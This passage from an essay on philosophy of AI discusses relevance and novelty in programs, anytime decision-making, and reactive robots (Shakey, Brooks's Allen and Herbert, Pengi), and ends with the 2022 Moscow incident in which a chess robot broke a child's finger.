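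*John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes making the same offer to the language model Claude, which was pretending to control a table of blocks. Claude said that it couldn't accept a squirtgun and that the blogger couldn't reach the blocks, but it offered to add a red block. When he proposed that they just declare who owned what, Claude agreed and joked about using its new squirtgun to threaten uncooperative pyramids.

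This was a single informal conversation, and Claude may have seen Haugeland's example in training, since it had been in print for forty years. But nobody had listed for Claude which facts about squirtguns matter in a trade. If the objection is that a computer can pick out relevant facts only when a programmer has decided in advance which facts could be relevant, it now looks wrong.

Dreyfus would not have had to give up his whole position. His main target was programs that store facts and apply rules to them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that common sense may not be a body of knowledge at all, but a know-how about what to do in a vast number of special cases, and that it may well depend on recognising patterns. They also thought researchers had abandoned early neural networks too soon. A network trained on an enormous number of examples is much closer to what they described than SHRDLU was.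 The success of such networks counts against their pessimism but supports a good part of their diagnosis. (Dreyfus also thought that relevance depends on having a body and needs, which a language model doesn't obviously have.)

Whether the games in ARC-AGI-3 are an open world depends on whether we take the designers' view or the player's. The designers listed every object and rule, but a system playing for the first time doesn't have that list, so the games contain real surprises for it. These surprises are limited, because a player can assume that everything relevant is somewhere in the game, whereas the result of a horse race can depend on something outside it, such as a death in a jockey's family.

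A person at a café table can't assume that what matters is on the board, or even in the café. Language models now handle open-ended requests about real documents and real people, so they also deal with unlisted possibilities outside games. But such requests make a poor test, because nobody knows in advance everything a good answer should take into account. The scored evidence that programs can cope with novelty comes from simulations, and it is much stronger in 2026 than anything Dreyfus had to explain.

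### What the bottle cap requires

Suppose a dark bottle cap stands on h7, where Black's pawn should be, in the position with the undefended knight. Only one pawn in a million looks as much like a bottle cap as this object does, and for each of the other twelve labels the figure is one in a hundred million. If the camera program starts with all thirteen labels (twelve kinds of piece and an empty square) equally likely, the probability that the object is a black pawn comes out as

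10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 12 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.89.

The program gives the label "pawn" a fairly high probability, although the object looks almost nothing like a pawn. The probabilities of the listed labels must add up to one, which leaves no probability for the case where none of them fits.

A programmer can add the label "something else". If one object in a thousand is something else, and one in a thousand of those would look like this, then the probability of "something else" is about 92 per cent, and the program has detected that its categories fail. This requires much less than surprise in Davidson's sense, which involves thoughts about one's own beliefs. It is closer to what Dennett asked of a snack-making robot, which was to be "surprised" to find the beer glass glued to the shelf because it had expected otherwise.

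The weak point is the second "one in a thousand", which is meant to describe how things that nobody has thought of will look. If the programmer sets it too high, the program will report every badly lit knight as an unknown object, and if she sets it too low, the program will mistake the cap for a pawn again.

The program that wrongly calls the cap a pawn will still play the right move. It treats h7, the king's escape square, as occupied, finds that taking the knight allows mate on the back row, and leaves the knight alone. A program that reports "something else" and then treats h7 as empty will take the knight and get mated. Like the Monopoly program after the hard changes of class, it detects the novelty but does worse than it might have done without detecting it.

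To use what it has noticed, the program needs a new category for things that count as pawns without looking like them. Until now it has identified pawns by their appearance, so it has to separate a pawn's appearance from its role. Pengi had roles that different objects could fill, but its designers had fixed the criteria for each role. Attempts to defend KataGo showed that training a network on many examples doesn't guarantee that it will form the category it needs. A human player can form the category from one bottle cap, though she already has a lot of experience with things that stand in for other things.

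She also has to decide whether the cap stands in for anything. If the players put it on h7 at the start because the box was a pawn short, it is a pawn. If somebody has just opened a beer and dropped the cap on the board, h7 is empty, the king can escape there, and taking the knight is a good move. The two caps may look identical, but they differ in how they got there and what the players meant by them.

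Suppose the program has been treating the cap as a pawn, and the opponent picks it up and throws it away. The program should conclude that Black has only two pawns, that the king has an escape square and that it can safely take the knight. It can work all this out from the rules once it corrects the entry for h7. But it can't work out from the rules whether to recheck the other squares for litter, whether it misread the board in earlier games at this café, or whether the opponent, who saw it pass up a good capture, now expects it to pass up the next one.

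## What does it take to act in a world that does not wait?

The opponent at the café table may throw the bottle cap away while the program is still working out whether it is a pawn. The program would then be choosing a move for a position that no longer exists. An engine that receives its positions as text never has this problem. It can lose by running out of time, but the best move does not change while it thinks.

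### How long to think

A chess program playing on a clock already has to balance the quality of its move against the time it takes to choose one. Programmers have a simple way to handle this, called an *anytime algorithm*, which has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it and usually has a better one the longer it runs. The plain chess program becomes an anytime algorithm if it searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move from the last search it completed.

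Suppose the program scores 100,000 positions a second, and each side always has 20 legal moves. In the position with the undefended knight, searching three half-moves ahead covers 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 positions. This takes less than a tenth of a second, and the program rates the capture best. Searching a fourth half-move adds 160,000 positions, so the program finds the mate after about 1.7 seconds. It therefore blunders if it has to move after one second, but not if it has two. A fifth half-move would take another 32 seconds.

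When the world changes during the decision, waiting has a further cost, because the answer may be out of date when it arrives. In a simple model, the quality of a decision after t seconds of thought is 1 − e^(−t/τ), which rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. Changes come at random, λ of them a second on average, and any change makes the decision worthless. The expected value of thinking for t seconds is then

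V(t) = (1 − e^(−t/τ)) × e^(−λt),

which is highest at

t* = τ ln(1 + 1/(λτ)).

The table sets τ to one second. It compares thinking for the best length of time with a ready-made reaction that takes a hundredth of a second but has a quality of only 0.3.

| Changes, on average | Best thinking time | Value of thinking | Value of the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As long as possible | Close to 1 | 0.30 |
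| One every ten seconds | 2.4 seconds | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| One a second | 0.7 seconds | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Ten a second | 0.1 seconds | 0.04 | 0.27 |

So thinking is well worth it in a slow world, but once a change comes every second, the crude reaction is slightly better.

Most changes around a game at a café table, such as somebody's coffee arriving, don't affect the best move. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) proposed using this fact to decide again at every moment with little computation. The reasons for doing something now are mostly the same as they were a moment ago, so a system that records what each conclusion depends on has to rework only the conclusions whose reasons have changed.

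Finding the ideal amount of thought also takes thought. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) makes a similar point about perception. To know the best question to ask of the world next, an agent would have to know every source of information, every decision it might face and all the consequences. Kirsh considers this impossible in practice. The problem gets easier if each activity comes with a few questions, such as whether to stop now.

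### Shakey and the door

Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, planned before it moved. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues describe it in *Shakey* (2017) as an electronics rack on wheels with sensors on top. The robot stored the state of its world as sentences of logic, such as `doorstatus(d1, open)` for a door and `inroom(o1, r2)` for an object in a room. A program called STRIPS used these sentences to plan a sequence of actions that would reach a goal.

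A planner that only prints its plan can stop there, but things go wrong when a robot carries the plan out. Another program, PLANEX, therefore monitored Shakey's progress. It replanned after a failure and took advantage of any occasion when Shakey was closer to its goal than expected. Shakey also persisted within some single actions. To go through a door, it went down a list of conditions, took the action listed for the first one that was true, and started again from the top.

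| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| In front of the door, and it is open | Go through |
| Near the door, and it is open | Line up with it |
| Near the door, and its state is unknown | Take a picture of it |
| The door is closed | Report failure |
| Anything else | Drive to a point near the door |

Few robots seem easier to credit with beliefs than Shakey. Its sentence about the door can be true or false, Shakey can correct it with a picture, and it affects what Shakey does next. Shakey also has a separate entry for not knowing. If somebody shuts the door after Shakey has looked at it, the sentence becomes false, like the entry for a mistyped knight in a chess program, but Shakey has ways of finding out.

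Shakey's builders also simplified its surroundings. It operated in about half a dozen rooms furnished with large geometric blocks, which they painted so that its camera could pick out the edges. They added dark baseboards, which Shakey used to correct its estimate of its position. Feigenbaum remembers it computing its models slowly and laboriously, and doubts that it travelled a kilometre in total.

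He also reports that by November 2014, three robots at Carnegie Mellon University had travelled a combined 1,000 kilometres through its buildings on their own. The robotics researchers he telephoned all described their machines as grandchildren of Shakey. The connection is loose, and he was speaking at a celebration, but Shakey's pace was probably due a good deal to the computers of its day.

### Letting the world keep the records

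Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the stored model itself was the mistake. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should sense it often instead of maintaining a description of it. (The title is a reply to people who kept pointing out what his robots couldn't do. An elephant can't play chess either, but its intelligence is still worth studying.)

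Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest kept it away from obstacles by treating every sonar echo as a push that weakens with the square of the distance. If a person stood one metre in front of Allen and a wall was two metres behind it, the push from the person would be four times as strong as the push from the wall, and Allen would back away towards the middle of the gap. The second layer made it wander in a new direction about every ten seconds, and the third made it head for distant places.

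A higher layer takes control by blocking or replacing a lower layer's messages. In most of the robots, each message the higher layer sends to do this works for only about 0.08 seconds, so the lower layer regains control almost at once if the higher one stops sending. This handles time pressure well, because a reaction is always available while the slower layers are still running, and no part of the robot has to compute how long to spend on a decision.

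Another robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from desks. One part used a laser to look for can-like shapes and steered the robot until its arm faced a can, but sent the arm no message. The arm started moving when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and Herbert would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

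An observer can predict Herbert's behavior quite well in an office by assuming it believes there is a can in front of it. But no state in Herbert has the function of recording that a can is there. The arm responds when the wheels are still, as they usually are when Herbert is in front of a can, and the hand would also close on a stapler. Someone who defines belief by dispositions to act can still credit Herbert with the belief, but a representationalist, who looks for a state with the right content, would have trouble finding one.

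It can be just as unclear what such a robot's behaviour is about. Brooks describes a robot whose program followed moving objects by switching between two unreliable visual routines, one that tracked a blob and one that detected motion. The robot chased a black trash can on a string, a blue toy car on a blue floor and a pink plastic flamingo. Its program did not represent identifiable objects, though a spectator would say that the robot was chasing the flamingo.

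Brooks concluded that representations appear "only in the eye or mind of the observer". University at Buffalo's *Brooks*, a page of course notes on his "Intelligence without Representation", quotes this view and equates it with Dennett's intentional stance. That seems only half right, since Dennett held that how well the stance works is an objective fact about the system. Kirsh objects that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals vary with things outside, such as edges, and if that is enough for representation, Brooks accepts representations too. On Kirsh's reading, Brooks rejects only symbols that a system can combine and manipulate.

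Toto, a later robot, had a map of landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each time it recognised a new landmark, one of a stock of identical small programs became the record of that place and was linked to the records of neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to send Toto somewhere, activation spread from the goal along these links and guided it there. Toto therefore had states about places it couldn't sense at the time, a bit like the desert ant's record of where its nest is. Brooks emphasises that the map was not stored centrally. He also writes that the records become more active "if they believe" they match the robot's location, though he was probably not making a philosophical claim.

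His case for starting with robots like these was partly historical. Life began roughly 3.5 billion years ago and insects appeared 450 million years ago, but people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that moving about and reacting must be the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is rather simple once a creature can do both. He acknowledged that someone could instead conclude that everything sped up because evolution had hit upon symbols, but replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair comparison in 1990, but it can't show that symbols are useless to a robot that already moves well.

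The general idea is back in fashion. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a recent remark by Brooks that the term "Embodied AI" is "having its moment in the sun right now".

### The bee I am attacking

Agre and Chapman's Pengi, the video-game program that represented roles instead of particular objects, also had no stored model of the world. In its game, a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees, which can sting the penguin or kick cubes back. A sliding cube kills any creature it hits.

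An ordinary program would name each object, say BEE-34 and BEE-35, and keep an up-to-date record of each. Pengi instead keeps track of *the-bee-I-am-attacking*, whichever bee that is. Agre calls this *deictic representation*, after the linguists' term for words such as "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking. Pengi can do the same things about the next bee as it did about the last, without having to work out that the two cases are alike.

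Pengi's best trick uses two ice cubes. When no cube lines up with a bee, Pengi kicks one so that it stops against another, in line with the bee, and then kicks it again. It makes the first kick because it can trace on the screen where the cube will stop. It makes the second because a cube is now in line with a bee and the path is clear; the first kick plays no part in that decision. Pengi has no stored plan for this, so it has none to abandon if another bee knocks the cube away between kicks. Agre and Chapman (1987) write in *Pengi* that "one continually decides what to do now". Agre reports that Pengi plays a little better than he does and wins from time to time.

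Pengi's states look like beliefs when Agre writes them out. *The-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me* is true or false, and Pengi acts on it. But the hyphens indicate that each state is a single unit without parts. In one of Agre's everyday examples, nothing in the state *the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty* marks it as about the same cup as *the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach*. Evans's generality constraint requires thoughts to share parts that the thinker can recombine. Pengi fails this test, which the plain chess program passes easily with its 64 entries.

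Sitting outside a café, Agre put his coffee mug on his newspaper to hold it down in the wind. When he later picked up the mug to drink, the newspaper blew away. He had been treating one object as two things, the cup he was drinking from and the weight on his paper. He suggests that people can learn to register that the two are the same, whereas Pengi's designers would have to add a state for that.

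The game also makes many things easier for Pengi. Pengi can always see the whole board, so nothing is behind it, and Agre admits that it "stands transfixed in front of its video screen". The bees are all alike, so it never needs to remember which is which. But Agre points out that the game is harder than ordinary life in another way, because the bees are trying to kill the player.

### What nobody can sense yet

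Kirsh accepts that a creature can do a lot by reacting. In a jigsaw puzzle, a player can find out whether a piece fits by trying it, and one correct piece never spoils another, so looking is enough and the player doesn't need to think ahead. In chess, the player does. In the position with the undefended knight, capturing it looks inviting, but the reason not to is a check on a8 that hasn't happened yet. Kirsh argues that a creature can rely on what it perceives only if the cues in front of it determine what to do and doing it has no irreversibly bad results later.

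Many ordinary activities don't meet this condition. Kirsh's examples include taking precautions against things still out of sight, following advice or a recipe, working out how much paper a parcel needs, and creative activities such as conversation. He also mentions dealing with other people, which requires predicting their behaviour. Making tea for guests combines several of these. Pouring and stirring may need only good reactions, but someone has to provide enough cups and stack the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour.

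Information about absent things can also change what a person perceives. If you hear that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident, you expect to see him on crutches, so you may recognise him from further away. Kirsh thinks this is impossible to explain without concepts, because the hearer must have some lasting record of the friend that the news can change.

This gives us a fairly good test for telling a belief from a mere reaction: whether the state still guides action when the thing it is about has no effect on the senses. Shakey's sentence about a door in another room and Toto's map pass this test, but the signal from the beam in Herbert's hand does not. Pengi is in between. After it kicks an ice cube, it marks the cube that the moving one will hit, so it represents a collision that hasn't happened, but it gets this entirely from what is on the screen.

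As Kirsh understands him, Brooks would answer that searching memory and reasoning about the results take too long for most actions. Kirsh replies that a speaker composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, and that concepts must be involved, even if nobody can say how.

Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead inside the chess network Leela, although its choice of move without search looks like a pure reaction from the outside. A quick response can therefore include a representation of something that hasn't happened yet.

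Dreyfus made a bolder claim than Brooks, that people's skilled coping involves no represented beliefs or goals. On this view, an experienced driver on a familiar road responds directly to what the situation calls for. Most drivers will recognise the experience, but Kirsh warns that introspection is misleading here. He argues that fluent speakers aren't aware of putting their words together either, yet any reasonable account of what they do has to mention their concepts and beliefs. Kirsh also drives home on autopilot, until he has to choose between the boulevard and the highway. He then considers what each drive would be like, which he can't perceive from where he is.

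Herbert finds cans without representing them, but if Dreyfus is right about the driver, skilled people do much the same, so we can't count this against Herbert. We also have to decide whether the driver believes the light is red. She stops for it, which is enough for a dispositionalist. A representationalist who accepted Dreyfus's account would have to say she stops without believing the light is red, at least until somebody asks her why she stopped. I find that hard to accept, and it seems more likely that she has a representation she doesn't notice.

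### The finger on the square

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at a tournament in Moscow. The Associated Press's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces, then grabs his finger as he tries to make a move, and four adults struggle to free him. According to The Washington Times (2022), the boy had quickly moved a piece onto the square the robot had just cleared, and it took about 15 seconds to free his finger.

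The video shows the order of events but not why the gripper closed. IoT World Today's *Chess Robot Breaks Child’s Finger* attributes the accident to the boy's move, which it reports left the robot too little time to respond. Sergei Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the federation had rented the robot, which had appeared at many earlier events without incident. 92.9 NIN's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks 7-Year-Old Boy’s Finger During Tournament* quotes him as saying that the organisers would try to understand what had happened, and that the operators would apparently have to think about better protection. None of this establishes what went wrong inside the machine, which may have misread the square, carried out an outdated command, or had no means of detecting a hand.

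A program that represents only the board leaves out most of what matters when a robot plays on a physical one. In chess notation, a capture happens all at once. Black's rook is on d8 and White's knight is on d4, then the knight is gone, the rook is on d4 and it is White's turn. A robot arm has to lift the knight off, put it down somewhere, and then move the rook. For a few seconds, d4 is empty and the rook is still on d8. The rules include no such stage in a move, but an impatient child may take the empty square as a sign that the robot has finished.

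The child's hand is then where the arm is going, and the program cannot represent the hand if it can only record a square as empty or holding a piece. A stronger engine wouldn't help, because neither its search nor its evaluation function deals with hands. A program with no state for the finger could not have weighed it against the piece, so a spectator who said that the robot wanted the piece and didn't care about the finger would be suggesting a choice it could not have made.

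A robot arm can give fingers some protection without having any beliefs about them. Allen had a reflex that stopped it when something was right in front of it, and a robot arm could likewise stop when it meets resistance or when something crosses a beam above the board. The reflex has to be the right one, because a hand that closed when its beam was broken, as Herbert's did, could trap a finger.

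Such a reflex would also stop the arm for a sleeve or a falling pawn, and it works only once the hand is already in the way. To avoid a square that a child is about to reach for, the program would have to predict what the child will do, which is the kind of task on Kirsh's list. It would also have to make that prediction in less time than a hurried child takes to put down a piece.
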